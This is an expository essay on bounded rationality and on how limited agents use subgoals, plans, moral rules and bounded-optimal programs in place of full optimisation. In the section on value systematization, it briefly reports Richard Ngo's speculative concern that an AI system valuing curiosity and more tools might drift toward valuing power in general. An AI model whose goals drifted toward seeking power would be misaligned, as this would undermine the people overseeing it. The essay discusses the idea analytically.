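$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{\varphi} T_i(\varphi)\,\big(W(\varphi) - P_i(\varphi)\big)$$

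A program exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible profits grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no program can exploit if the time the program takes to choose its trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number.

This requirement means that prices must reflect patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a quick program can produce an endless series of theorems, each with a very long proof, and the market keeps pricing them at 0.6. A trader could buy a share in one, wait for its proof, take a profit of 0.4 and buy the next. It would never risk more than 0.6, and its profit would have no limit. To prevent this, the prices of such theorems must approach 1 long before their proofs arrive. If no fast program can predict the digits of π better than chance, the price for each possible digit must settle near 10%.

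The market sets each price so that the trading programs' purchases and sales balance. For example, suppose that at price *p*, one program buys 10 × (0.8 − *p*) shares in a statement and another buys 30 × (0.4 − *p*). At a price of 0.5, the first buys three shares and the second sells three, so the market itself risks nothing. If the statement is true, the first program gains 1.5 and the second loses the same amount. Each program has a limited budget, so those that keep losing have less and less influence on later prices.

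Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run such a market, but their method is far too slow to use. To set one day's prices, it tries possible price lists by brute force and tests each against the possible combinations of truth values for the statements on sale. Each additional statement can double the number of combinations, as in Cherniak's check for consistent beliefs.

Its guarantees also apply only in the long run. We could replace the market's prices for the first million days with any other prices, and the market would still satisfy the definition. Someone who has to bet today therefore learns little from the theory about what the odds should be. The theory doesn't help a mathematician decide what to work on either. The new proofs come from outside the market in a fixed order, so she would still have to choose between looking for a lemma and checking a few more small cases.

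## Plans, subgoals and rules that stand in for the goal

Working out what best serves a goal takes too long to repeat at every step, so most agents, most of the time, aim at something simpler that usually leads the same way. This may be a subgoal, such as a lemma that a mathematician spends a week proving because her theorem depends on it, or a rule that the agent follows without asking why. Aiming at the substitute can save a lot of computation, but it will sometimes lead the agent to choose an action that serves the goal less well than another would.

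### Choosing a halfway point

Suppose a driver in a city with a grid of streets wants to reach a junction five blocks east and five blocks north. At each junction she can go in four directions, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of ten moves. Choosing a halfway point shortens this search, as a lemma shortens the search for a proof. If she first decides to pass through the junction two blocks east and three north, each half of the trip has only 1,024 possible sequences, or 2,048 in total.

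But she no longer considers any route that avoids the halfway junction. Of the 252 routes that reach her destination in ten moves, only 100 pass through that junction. If some streets are slower than others, the fastest route may be one of the 152 she has ruled out. A badly chosen halfway point, such as a junction west of her starting point, would rule out all 252.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals by weighing the quality of the resulting plan against the computation needed to find it. In their example, someone who wants to walk from work to the post office heads first for a café, because she already knows the way there and can easily plan the rest. They score a subgoal *z*, for an agent at *s*, as

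$$R(s, z) = \sum_{\pi,\, t} P(\pi, t \mid s, z)\,\big[R(\pi) - t\big]$$

Here π is the plan that the agent's search method finds, *t* is the time the search takes, and *R*(π) is minus the number of steps in the plan. The score for a whole trip is the sum over its stages. If the direct route has 10 steps and takes 8 units of planning, it scores −18. If the route through the café has 12 steps but takes only 3 units of planning, it scores −15. She should therefore take the longer walk, although an ideal agent would take the direct route.

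Whether a subgoal helps depends on the search method. Breadth-first search checks every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and remembers all the places it has visited. Iterative deepening tries every path of one step, then starts again with paths of two steps, then three. It takes longer but needs to remember only the current path. On a simple grid, a subgoal at the midpoint reduced the work for both methods. It increased the work for an agent that moved at random until it reached the goal, because that agent could well have arrived without passing through the midpoint.

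To test the theory, Correa and colleagues had people learn small networks of eight places by travelling between them on a screen. Each person saw one of 30 networks drawn at random from a much larger set. During a trip, the screen showed only the connections from the current place, and the layout was random, so people could not judge distances by eye. The researchers then asked which place each person would visit on the way from one location to another. They analysed data from 806 people, after excluding 146 whose routes were too inefficient.

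Correa and colleagues found that planning costs predicted the answers better than two rival theories of what subgoals are for, when they assumed the search method that needs little memory. An even better predictor was how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places, as a bridge in the middle of a town does. People may use this measure instead of doing the full calculation, because finding the best subgoals by brute force takes more computation than solving the original problem.

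Most of this evidence comes from people's own reports of their subgoals. When several routes tied for shortest, people had taken one that passed through their stated subgoal 75% of the time, compared with the 71% expected if they had chosen among those routes at random. The difference is statistically clear but small. The instructions also suggested that subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of how often they set them unprompted. *Learning to Decompose* reports that similar preferences emerge in neural networks that learn to travel through such graphs.

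An agent may even choose a subgoal to one side of its goal. *A space of goals* gives the example of "aiming off", a technique mountaineers use in poor visibility. Suppose a walker in fog wants to reach a bridge over a stream, but may drift up to 100 metres to either side. If she aims straight for the bridge, she won't know which way to turn when she reaches the stream. Half the time she will turn the wrong way, walk 100 metres and have to come back, so on average she walks 150 metres along the bank. If she aims 100 metres to the left of the bridge instead, someone watching her set off might reasonably conclude that she wasn't going there. But she can always turn right at the stream, and she walks 100 metres along the bank on average.

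### Why a limited agent sets goals at all

In everyday speech, a goal is something like getting a drink or finishing a report. An ideal agent might still do these things, but it would not need them as goals, because it would choose the course of action with the highest expected utility over its whole life.

Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020) argue in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit* that people need such goals because the full problem is too large. Someone who has decided to quench her thirst can ignore most of her surroundings and look for the nearest drinking fountain. She can also get there by a crude method, such as walking straight towards it and going round obstacles.

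The experiment tested how people pursue a goal once they have one. Each participant managed a farm on an alien planet and had ten rounds to bring five interacting measures close to target values. The score combined the final distance from the target with the size of the inputs used, and lower scores were better. The researchers recruited 180 people and analysed the 111 who passed the attention checks and reported no trouble understanding the task.

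People's median score was 116.0, compared with 4.7 for a program that calculated the best plan. People typically changed two inputs at a time, whereas the program changed four, and the size of people's inputs varied much more from round to round. The scoring rule penalised the square of each round's input, so using 100 units at once incurred ten times the penalty of using 10 units in each of ten rounds. A person who looks only one round ahead won't see the advantage of spreading the inputs out. She makes large changes when she is far from the target and small ones when she is near it.

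Prystawski and colleagues compared the best plan with models that looked only one round ahead, attended to only some of the connections between variables, or did both. In the paper's tables, one of these limited models best described about 93% of people, although the text gives a figure above 97%. The ideal model was not the best fit for anyone. People who seemed to plan ahead with a simplified picture of the farm had a median score of 112, which was better than the median of 162 for those who seemed to consider every connection but look only one round ahead.

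The researchers selected some starting positions that they predicted would be easier for people with these limits, but the scores there were no better. None of the models set subgoals. The results are good evidence that people pursue a given goal with limited foresight and attention, but they only indirectly support the explanation of why people have goals.

### When several goals compete

People usually have several goals at once, and one activity may serve more than one of them. Suppose someone has six goals. Activity A would achieve goals 2 to 5, B would achieve 1 to 3, and C would achieve 4 to 6. If she begins with the activity that achieves the most goals, she chooses A and then still needs both B and C, which would have achieved all six goals without A.

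Reichman, Lieder and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Challenges of Means Selection Problems*, studied how the pattern of connections between activities and goals affects people's choices. They made 20 networks, each with 24 activities and 24 goals. Each activity served four goals and each goal was served by four activities, so the networks differed only in which activities served which goals.

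The main measure was treewidth, which is 1 for a network without loops and generally rises as the loops become more entangled. When treewidth is low, a person can deal with one part of the network without much effect on the rest. One method always finds the best set of activities, but its running time doubles each time treewidth rises by one, so it takes about 500 times as long on the most entangled network in the experiments, with a treewidth of 14, as on the simplest, with a treewidth of 5. Reichman and colleagues doubt that people use anything so complicated, but suggest that simple methods, such as choosing the most useful activity first, may also work better when treewidth is low.

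In the first experiment, 655 people tried to achieve all the goals with as few activities as possible. The share who found a best solution fell from more than 90% on the simplest network to about 30% on the most entangled. People rated their motivation at 7.9 out of 9 on average, and it did not fall as the networks became more complex. In a second experiment, 545 people tried to achieve as many goals as they could with five activities. In a third, 600 people did the first task with a different display and familiar goals such as "get in shape". Performance fell as treewidth increased in both.

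In the first experiment, treewidth explained 45% of the variation between networks in how often people found the best solution. In the second, it explained only 20%, and the number of ways to build up a best solution was a better predictor. Still, the experiments show that people can fail to achieve a goal, or waste effort on it, without caring any less about it.

### Plans as limits on further thought

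Once an agent has chosen a subgoal or plan, it has to decide when to reconsider it. A limited agent that reconsidered everything at every moment would never get anything done.

The philosopher Michael Bratman has argued since the 1980s that much of the purpose of plans is to prevent this. His *Rational Planning Agency* describes plans as partial, meaning that they settle some questions about the future and leave others open. Someone who decides to give a dinner on Saturday no longer has to consider what to do that evening and can turn down other invitations without weighing them, but she still has to work out where to buy the food. A review of Bratman's book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists further requirements in his account, including that an agent needs a special reason to give up a plan and must be able to carry out all its plans together.

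*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this account into a design for an artificial agent. A filter first does a quick check of whether each new option is compatible with the agent's existing plans. The agent weighs the options that pass and normally ignores the rest. A second quick check can override the filter if an option looks important enough to justify reconsidering a plan.

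Suppose our driver has booked her van into a garage for three o'clock, and ten offers of extra work arrive. Weighing an offer properly takes her five minutes, while checking whether it clashes with the garage takes ten seconds. If seven clash and she rejects them without weighing them, she spends about 17 minutes instead of 50. But one of those seven might pay so well that she ought to move the appointment. She could weigh any offer above £300, whatever it clashes with. The price is at the top of each message, so this check takes almost no time. A limit of £20 would save her little time, because she would still weigh nearly every offer.

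Ideally, an agent would reconsider a plan exactly when doing so would improve it. It usually can't know this without reconsidering, so it has to rely on signs that are easy to check, such as the price. As a result, it will sometimes keep to a plan it would have dropped if it had reconsidered.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends partly on how quickly its surroundings change. *Introducing the Tileworld* describes a simulated world for studying such questions. A robot moves around a grid and scores points by using tiles to fill holes, which appear and disappear unpredictably. Researchers can change both how the robot reasons and how the world behaves.

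Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents with different degrees of commitment to their plans. A bold agent, which carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, did better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted less time on planning. A cautious agent, which reconsidered at every opportunity, did better when the world changed quickly, because it didn't keep walking towards holes that had disappeared. The results also depended on how much information the agent had and how reliably its actions worked.

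A simple calculation shows how the balance between boldness and caution shifts. Suppose the nearest hole is always ten steps away, each step takes ten seconds, and the hole has some chance of vanishing during each step. The bold agent plans once, walks all the way and only then finds out whether the hole is still there. The cautious agent plans again before every step and switches to a new hole if the old one has vanished. A third agent plans once but has an alarm that sounds as soon as its hole vanishes.

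| Chance per step that the hole vanishes | Time to plan | Holes per hour, bold | Holes per hour, cautious | Holes per hour, bold with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 second | 32 | 31 | 34 |
| 5% | 1 second | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| 1% | 5 seconds | 31 | 23 | 32 |
| 5% | 5 seconds | 21 | 18 | 25 |

The cautious agent overtakes the bold one in the faster world when planning takes one second, but the bold agent does better in both worlds when planning takes five. The agent with the alarm does best in every case, although a real agent would need some processing to watch for the change. The alarm has the same function as the override in Bratman, Israel and Pollack's design.

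The bold agent has the same goal as the cautious agent and, in three of the four cases, a better policy. If we saw it walk to an empty square, we might wrongly think it wanted to be there.

Bratman later considered a "two-tier" way of judging such behaviour. We first ask which habits of keeping or reconsidering plans have the best long-run consequences, then judge each decision by whether it follows from those habits, even if another decision would have turned out better. He thought a restricted version was right for people, but conjectured that an unrestricted one might suit the design of artificial agents with limited resources.

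### Rules for someone with a utilitarian aim

Moral philosophers had already worked out a similar idea for rules. A utilitarian thinks the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall. In principle she should trace the effects of every lie or broken promise on everyone it might affect, but she can't. John Stuart Mill answered in 1861 that people could use moral rules the way sailors use an almanac, which gives them the positions of the stars already calculated.

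The British philosopher R. M. Hare developed this into a two-level theory, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, learned so thoroughly that breaking them feels wrong. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited powers of thought, who would need only the critical level. Humans also need the intuitive level because they have too little time and information and tend to find excuses for what suits them.

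In 1956 J. J. C. Smart, another utilitarian, had given the classic objection to following rules. Suppose following a rule usually produces the most welfare, but breaking it would produce more in a particular case. If welfare is the reason for having the rule, following it in that case defeats its purpose. Smart called this "rule worship". He aimed the objection at people who think a rule determines which action is right, and was happy to use rules as rough guides.

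Hare's defenders can reply that the rule is a way of deciding what to do, not a standard of what is right, and that an agent may do better by following it than by looking for exceptions. Suppose that in 5 of every 100 cases breaking a promise would gain 10 units of welfare, and in the other 95 it would lose 10. Someone who examines each case and judges correctly 90% of the time will find 4.5 of the real exceptions on average and gain 45 units. But she will also break 9.5 promises that she should have kept and lose 95 units, so she would do better to keep every promise without looking for exceptions. If she judged correctly 99% of the time, she would come out 40 units ahead, but if examining each case used up half a unit, she would end up 10 behind.

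This reply is strong where exceptions are rare and hard to recognise. It does not help when the agent can see at once, and with good reason to be confident, that breaking the rule would be better. Hare accepted that a person may then have to break it, though he thought someone with a good upbringing would still feel reluctant. Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could keep the two levels of thinking separate. For the rule to work, the agent must resist breaking it even when the arguments for doing so look good, and this may be difficult if she also believes the rule is only a device.

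Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, give this kind of theory a mathematical form. Their agent has to decide how much of a moral situation to represent and how far ahead to trace the consequences. *Breadth*, *b*, counts the parties and the connections between them that the agent distinguishes. *Depth*, *H*, is the number of steps it looks ahead. With a total budget *B*, it must satisfy

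$$\alpha b + \beta b H^p \le B$$

where α and β set the costs of representing the situation and reasoning about it, and *p* is at least 1. If α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 120, an agent with a breadth of 10 can look 11 steps ahead. With a breadth of 20 it can look 5 steps ahead, and with 40 only 2. Two people with the same values may therefore disagree because one considers more of those affected and the other looks further into the future.

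In this framework, a moral rule saves computation by removing options before the agent compares them. If an agent has four options at each of ten steps and a rule forbids one at each step, the number of plans falls from 1,048,576 to 59,049. But as the agent considers more people and more steps, it has more ways to break a rule, and eventually the rules may forbid every plan.

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the limits with a small model of content moderation. The network has two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. To a moderator who looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three seems better, scoring −0.088 against −0.297 for sanctioning only the extremists. Over an unlimited period it is worse, scoring −0.955 against −0.634, because the sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly. A moderator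 who looks ten steps ahead sanctions only the extremists. A moderator who followed the rule "never sanction someone merely for being connected to extremists" would make the same choice without looking ahead at all.

Too little breadth can do the same harm as too little depth. If the moderator treats the extremists and the connector as one group, she cannot sanction the extremists alone, no matter how far ahead she looks.

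Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers in the model, so it shows how a shortcut can go wrong rather than how often one does. They also describe whole ethical theories as strategies for saving computation, though they acknowledge that these descriptions are caricatures. Many philosophers who believe in moral duties would reject the description, because they think that even an archangel, who has no need to save computation, should keep promises. For them, keeping a promise does not stand in for another goal, so an observer who sees someone keep a promise cannot tell from this alone whether she is saving computation or doing what she ultimately cares about.

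### Can the stand-in replace the goal?

An agent that follows a stand-in for long enough may come to want it for its own sake. Mill gave the example of money, which people first want for what it buys and may end up wanting more than anything it could buy. In the 1930s the psychologist Gordon Allport described a former sailor who longs for the sea, although he first went to sea only to earn a living.

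In *Value systematization*, a 2023 post about how people's and AI systems' values become coherent, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes one way goals might change. In his account, an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake, along with many other things, may become a utilitarian. She then values honesty only as a means of increasing welfare, and starts to lie when lying is useful.

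Ngo thinks that agents balance simplicity against keeping the values they already have. A broad value can take more computation to apply. For example, a utilitarian who worked everything out from first principles would be very slow, but she can store intermediate goals and pursue those in most cases, which spreads the computation over many decisions. Narrow values can be slow to apply too, as when religious scholars argue for years about how an old rule applies to modern life.

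One commenter under the post saw no reason why an agent would give up its values for a simpler one. If it cares about three things and finds a single measure that tracks them all, it can use the measure for quick decisions and check now and then that the three things are still doing well. The commenter offered a different explanation. People think about the world at several levels, from individuals to whole economies, and translate their values from one level to another. If ℓ is a detailed state of the world, *h* a broad description of it and *u* the agent's original utility function, the translated value is roughly

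$$u'(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(\ell) \mid h\,\big]$$

Suppose a mayor cares only about whether two friends have jobs, and each job is worth 10 to her. Each friend has a 90% chance of a job if the local economy grows and a 60% chance if it shrinks, so growth is worth 18 to her and decline is worth 12. She can compare budgets by their effect on growth, without working out how each one affects her friends. If the friends move away, local growth no longer affects her goal. An ideal agent would notice this at once, but a mayor who has stored only the numbers 18 and 12 may go on pursuing growth, like the rat that keeps pressing the lever after the food has lost its value.

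The commenter thought that translated values save processing and should remain means to the original ends. But people forget which values are means and which are ends, so the more often they reason about economies or humanity as a whole, the more they come to care about these things for their own sake. On this account, a limit on memory or attention changes the person's goal.

Ngo agreed that this kind of drift is probably part of the explanation, but thought another process was more important. People's original values are often too vague to settle hard cases. Many people think it right to divert a runaway trolley with a lever to save several lives, wrong to push someone in front of it, and irrelevant whether one uses a lever or one's hands. These judgements don't fit together easily, and someone might adopt a broader principle because it would at least give an answer, without having forgotten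 anything. The commenter replied that people facing such conflicts hesitate and then choose whichever value matters more to them, so they don't need a new principle.

Another commenter compared moral judgement to chess. As players improve, they learn more exceptions to the rules they started with, so experience can make an agent's working principles more complicated. Evidence also suggests that the urge to systematise morality varies between groups. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that university students readily gave reasons for their moral judgements, often by asking whether anyone had come to harm, while working-class adults living nearby were often puzzled that he wanted reasons at all. Everyone has limited memory, so memory limits alone can't explain this difference.

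Ngo's main concern was that an AI system that values curiosity and access to more tools might come to value power in general. He also suggested that this might happen less in AI systems than in people, because human brains are much more limited in size and in the data they learn from, and so have more need of simple values. He called the idea speculative, and neither he nor the commenters had an experiment that could separate the two explanations. Such an experiment could remind people of a stand-in's original purpose and give them time to think. Those who had merely lost track of the original goal would be expected to return to it, while those who had adopted a broader value to settle hard cases would be expected to keep it.

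Mathematicians' preference for elegance may be a case of this drift. They have practical reasons to like short, surprising proofs, which are easier to check, remember and adapt to other problems. A student who learns to look for elegance because it leads to useful results could later prefer an elegant theorem that leads to none. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians accepted the result but still wanted a proof without the long list of cases.

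That wish doesn't show that they had come to value elegance for itself, because a shorter proof might also have given them methods for other problems. Elegance also may not have begun as a means. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that beauty was the first test of mathematics, and he was proud that his own work had no practical use. A better way to test whether a mathematician values elegance for itself would be to offer her an elegant proof that she knew would never help anyone prove anything further, and see how much time she would give up to read it.

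## Choosing the best program instead of the best action

A person who keeps every promise will sometimes take an action that serves her goal badly, and so will a robot that walks all the way to a hole before checking that it is still there. Both may still be following the best policy their limits allow. Russell and Subramanian make this idea precise by ranking programs instead of actions. They call an agent bounded-optimal if, of all the programs its machine can run, it runs the one that performs best across the situations it is likely to meet.

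### The best program for a given machine

Suppose a designer has a machine *M*, which can run any program in the set 𝓛, and expects it to face environment *E* with probability *p*(*E*). The value of a program *l* is the average utility of what happens when the machine runs it:

$$V(l, M) = \sum_{E} p(E)\; U\big(\mathrm{effects}(\mathrm{Agent}(l, M),\, E)\big)$$

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M)$$

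The effects include any delay caused by thinking, so the designer doesn't need to add a separate penalty for it. A chess program that thinks past its time limit gets the score for a lost game.

A machine with finite memory always has at least one best program, because only a finite number of programs fit in it. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. It can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of these play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score under tournament rules, even if nobody knows which one.

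The utility function is used only to compare programs, so the best program doesn't have to contain it. Suppose a driver's phone could run either of two programs each morning. One estimates her arrival time by the motorway and by the back road, and always picks the faster road, but she has to wait a minute for the answer. The other follows the rule "take the motorway unless the radio reports a jam". It answers at once, but on one morning in 20 it picks the wrong road and she arrives 10 minutes later than she could have. She loses an average of half a minute a day with the rule and a full minute with the estimate, so the rule is the better program, even though it doesn't refer to arrival times.

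If the wrong road made her 30 minutes late, the rule would lose her a minute and a half a day, and she should use the program that estimates arrival times. That program would also adapt if a new road opened, but the rule would not. So whether the goal is worth representing depends on the machine and on how varied its environment is.

### Three procedures and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian studied a simple machine so that they could prove that particular programs are the best for it. The machine has several decision procedures, each of which recommends an action after a fixed time. The quality of a procedure is the expected reward from the action it recommends. A program is a list of procedures that the machine runs in order. When the deadline arrives or the list ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure it has finished.

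In their example, a quick procedure has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, a medium one has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and a slow one has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds.

If the machine runs all three in order, it finishes the quick procedure after 2 seconds and the medium one after 7. It would need 14 seconds to finish the slow one, so it never does. When the deadline comes, there is a 20% chance that the machine has no answer, a 50% chance that it has only the quick answer, and a 30% chance that it has the medium answer. The expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the slow procedure gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

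| Program | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.16 |
| Medium only | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium, then slow | 0.25 |

The procedure with the best answers therefore makes a worse program than the medium one. Running the quick procedure before the medium one doesn't change the score. It adds 0.1 by giving the machine an answer worth 0.2 during the five seconds that the medium procedure takes, but it also lowers the score by 0.1 because it delays the medium answer by two seconds. If the quick procedure took only one second, the delay would lower the score by only 0.05. The two procedures together would then score 0.30, and no other program would score higher.

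A list of procedures is useful only when the deadline is uncertain. Russell and Subramanian proved that for a known deadline, the best program is the single procedure of highest quality that finishes in time. That is the medium procedure if the deadline is six seconds and the slow one if it is seven or more. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the score by a fixed amount *c*, the best program is the single procedure with the highest *q* − *ct*, where *q* is its quality and *t* its run time. If *c* is 0.05, the three procedures score 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the slow one is best.

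When the deadline is uncertain, at least one of the best lists runs its procedures in increasing order of quality, because the machine would ignore a worse answer that arrived after a better one. With 40 procedures, there are still about a trillion lists in that order. Russell and Subramanian's method avoids checking them all by storing the best results for partial lists, as the Held–Karp method does for routes. If the run times are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, the method takes on the order of a million steps.

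### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian applied their method to a simulated machine that reads the postcode on a letter and sends the letter to a bin. Each letter scored 1 in the right bin and 0 in the wrong one. The machine could also send an unread letter to a reject bin, for a score in between. It had to act before the next letter arrived, and the letters came at random intervals.

The machine could use any of 40 neural networks, with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network's accuracy rose with its run time *t* as 1 − *e*^(−0.9*t*), which gives 59% after one second, 83% after two and 93% after three. They compared the best list of networks with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which chose a network with a 50% or 90% chance of finishing.

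The best list and the best single network both performed best when about six letters arrived per minute. At that rate, the list did about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable, because it usually had some answer ready when a letter came early. When letters arrived more slowly, it gained mainly by rejecting fewer of them. The gain depends on the assumed accuracy curve, so a real sorter might gain more or less than 7%.

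### Allowing for a faster machine

The best program for one machine may not be the best for a slightly faster one, which makes it hard to prove anything general about best programs. Computer scientists have a similar difficulty when they compare algorithms, and usually handle it by ignoring constant factors. An algorithm that takes twice as long as another on every problem counts as equally good, but one that takes twice as long on small problems, ten times as long on larger ones, and so on without limit does not.

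Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. A program *l* has this property if some constant *k* and some size *n*₀ exist such that, for every other program *l′* and every *n* above *n*₀,

$$V^*(l,\, kM,\, n) \;\ge\; V^*(l',\, M,\, n)$$

Here *V*\* is a program's score in the worst environment of complexity *n*, and *kM* is a machine *k* times as fast as *M*. The program may score lower than other programs on *M*, as long as a fixed increase in speed would make up the difference on every sufficiently complex problem.

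A route planner that always takes three times as long as the best one meets this standard with *k* = 3. A planner that checks every possible route fails it because no constant *k* is large enough. To keep up with the Held–Karp method, it would need a machine about 150 million times as fast for 20 cities and about 6 × 10³⁰ times as fast for 40.

Russell and Subramanian also built a program that meets the standard whatever the deadline, by adapting the method of restarting with doubled time limits. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4 and so on. A machine four times as fast makes up for the time spent on earlier stages and for the mismatch between the time limits and the actual deadline.

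With the three procedures above, the stages are to do nothing, run the quick procedure, run it again, and run the slow procedure. A machine four times as fast has the quick answer after half a second and the slow answer after 2.75 seconds. The best list on the original machine has the quick answer after 2 seconds and the medium answer after 7, so the new program's answer is always at least as good. With the deadline between 0 and 10 seconds, the new program scores about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best list.

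Most of that gain comes from the faster machine, on which the best program would score about 0.58. On the original machine, the new program scores 0.16 because it keeps repeating the quick procedure and never finishes the slow one. A designer who knows the deadline's distribution and cannot buy a faster machine should therefore choose the list for that distribution.

The program also needs a stopping condition. If there is a deadline, a signal that it has arrived is enough. If each second of delay lowers the score instead, the designer has to set the quality of answer the program accepts, much like the aspiration level of Simon's satisficing agent. In the mail sorter, the program on a machine four times as fast was quicker and more accurate than the best list on the original machine at every average arrival rate Russell and Subramanian tried.

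### Games in which players pay for computation

When several agents interact, the best program for one depends on the programs the others run. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, study games in which each player chooses a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer program, to play for them. Player *i*'s utility has the form

$$u_i(\vec{t},\, \vec{a},\, \vec{c})$$

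where *t* is what the players privately know, *a* is the actions their machines take, and *c* is the complexity of the machines' computations. Complexity might measure running time, memory or the length of the program. It can also include the effort of switching from a familiar strategy to a new one.

Charging for computation can change the best choice in a one-player game. Suppose a player sees a large odd number. She can pass and receive $1, or say whether the number is prime, winning $2 if she is right and losing $1,000 if she is wrong. Under standard game theory, where computation is free, she should work out the answer however long the number is. If the computation would cost her more than $1, she should pass. Guessing would be much worse than passing. About one in 35 odd numbers with 31 digits is prime, so always answering "not prime" would lose her about $27 on average.

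For every number, there is a program that would earn her $2 with almost no computation. It is the one that always prints "prime" if the number is prime, and the one that always prints "not prime" if it isn't. But she can't tell which of the two to run without testing the number. In an ordinary game, a strategy that is best overall is also best for each thing the player might learn. Halpern and Pass's example shows that this fails when computation reduces the player's payoff.

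Subtracting a penalty for computation from players' payoffs can also leave a game without an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only her own. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Halpern and Pass score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, then subtract 1 if the player's program always makes the same move and 2 if it randomises.

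Against any given opponent, some fixed move does at least as well on average as any random mixture of moves. A player who randomises can therefore switch to that move and avoid the penalty of 1 for randomising, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But a pair of fixed moves isn't an equilibrium either, because at least one player could win by switching. If Anna plays rock, Ben should play paper, but then Anna should play scissors, and so on.

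The same problem arises even if the first 10,000 steps of computation are free. A player can toss a fair coin twice and play rock for two heads, paper for heads then tails, and scissors for tails then heads, starting again if both tosses are tails. This makes the three moves equally likely, but it has no fixed time limit. No program with a time limit can give a move a probability of exactly one third, because *m* tosses produce only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^*m*. Still, if each player stops after 10,000 tosses and plays rock when they are all tails, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy.

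Halpern and Pass proved that an equilibrium always exists if randomising is free, the players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines and random mixtures of them, and their possible private information is finite. They also use the cost of randomising to explain why professional tennis players switch the side they serve to more often than a random sequence would. A receiver could exploit the pattern, but if the points he would gain aren't worth the extra concentration, neither player has a reason to change. The behaviour also fits a simpler explanation, that people misjudge what random sequences look like.

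In Halpern and Pass's version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using memory lowers a player's payoff by more than counting the rounds would raise it, so cooperation can be an equilibrium. They suggest testing this explanation of cooperation by showing players how many rounds are left. If the players then cooperate less, keeping count had probably been a burden.

Information can also be worth more to a limited agent than to an ideal one. Halpern and Pass imagine a safe that contains a secret worth $1 million and has a combination of 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so their value is zero under the usual calculation. But knowing them reduces the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. At one per second, trying them all would take 12 days instead of 35,000 years.

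Sometimes the best program reports only part of the information it has. Suppose two players each hold a number with 1,000 binary digits, and the two numbers are either identical or agree in at most ten places. The players win if they can tell which is true after each sends a mediator at most 11 digits. Sending the first 11 digits is enough, because numbers that agree in at most ten places must differ in at least one of them. In standard theory, if a mediator can achieve an outcome in equilibrium, some mediator can also achieve it by asking the players to report everything they know. That result fails here because a full report would exceed the 11-digit limit.

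Halpern and Pass admit that a theorist who is free to choose the costs can explain almost any strategy. Resource-rational models have the same problem. An experiment like the one with the round counter avoids it.

### Finding the best program

Halpern and Pass leave out the effort players spend working out which machine is best. They think this is reasonable when players have enough experience to know how each machine behaves. In their one-player version, *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), the decision-maker has possibly false beliefs about how long a machine will run and how good its answer will be. Halpern and colleagues note that a theorist could also include the difficulty of thinking of an algorithm in the first place.

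Russell and Subramanian's approach raises the same question. Finding the best of 2⁶⁷'¹⁰⁸'⁸⁶⁴ chess programs is far harder than choosing a good move in one game. If perfect rationality is unreasonable because nobody can compute the ideal action, asking a designer to find the ideal program seems just as unreasonable.

One reply is that a standard can be useful even if nobody knows which program meets it. We can say that one route planner is better than another without knowing the best planner, and an agent can run a good program without having found it itself or being able to show that it is good. This reply defends bounded optimality as a way of judging agents, but doesn't help anyone build them.

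Being able to do the search in advance and use the result many times matters more to a designer. If six letters arrive every minute, the sorter handles 8,640 a day. Averaged over the first day's letters, a single search of about a million steps adds only about 120 steps per letter, and over a year it adds far fewer. Caching is worthwhile for the same reason, and both stop being worthwhile if the agent soon meets a different kind of problem.

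The designer doesn't need to start with perfect procedures either. Russell and Subramanian considered a machine that learns its procedures from experience. The resulting program falls short of the best program by at most the error in the procedures plus twice the error in the designer's estimates of quality. If each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best possible one in its class, and the estimates are within 0.01 of the truth, the program scores within 0.04 of the best one. This holds only with high probability, because the machine may happen to learn from unrepresentative examples.

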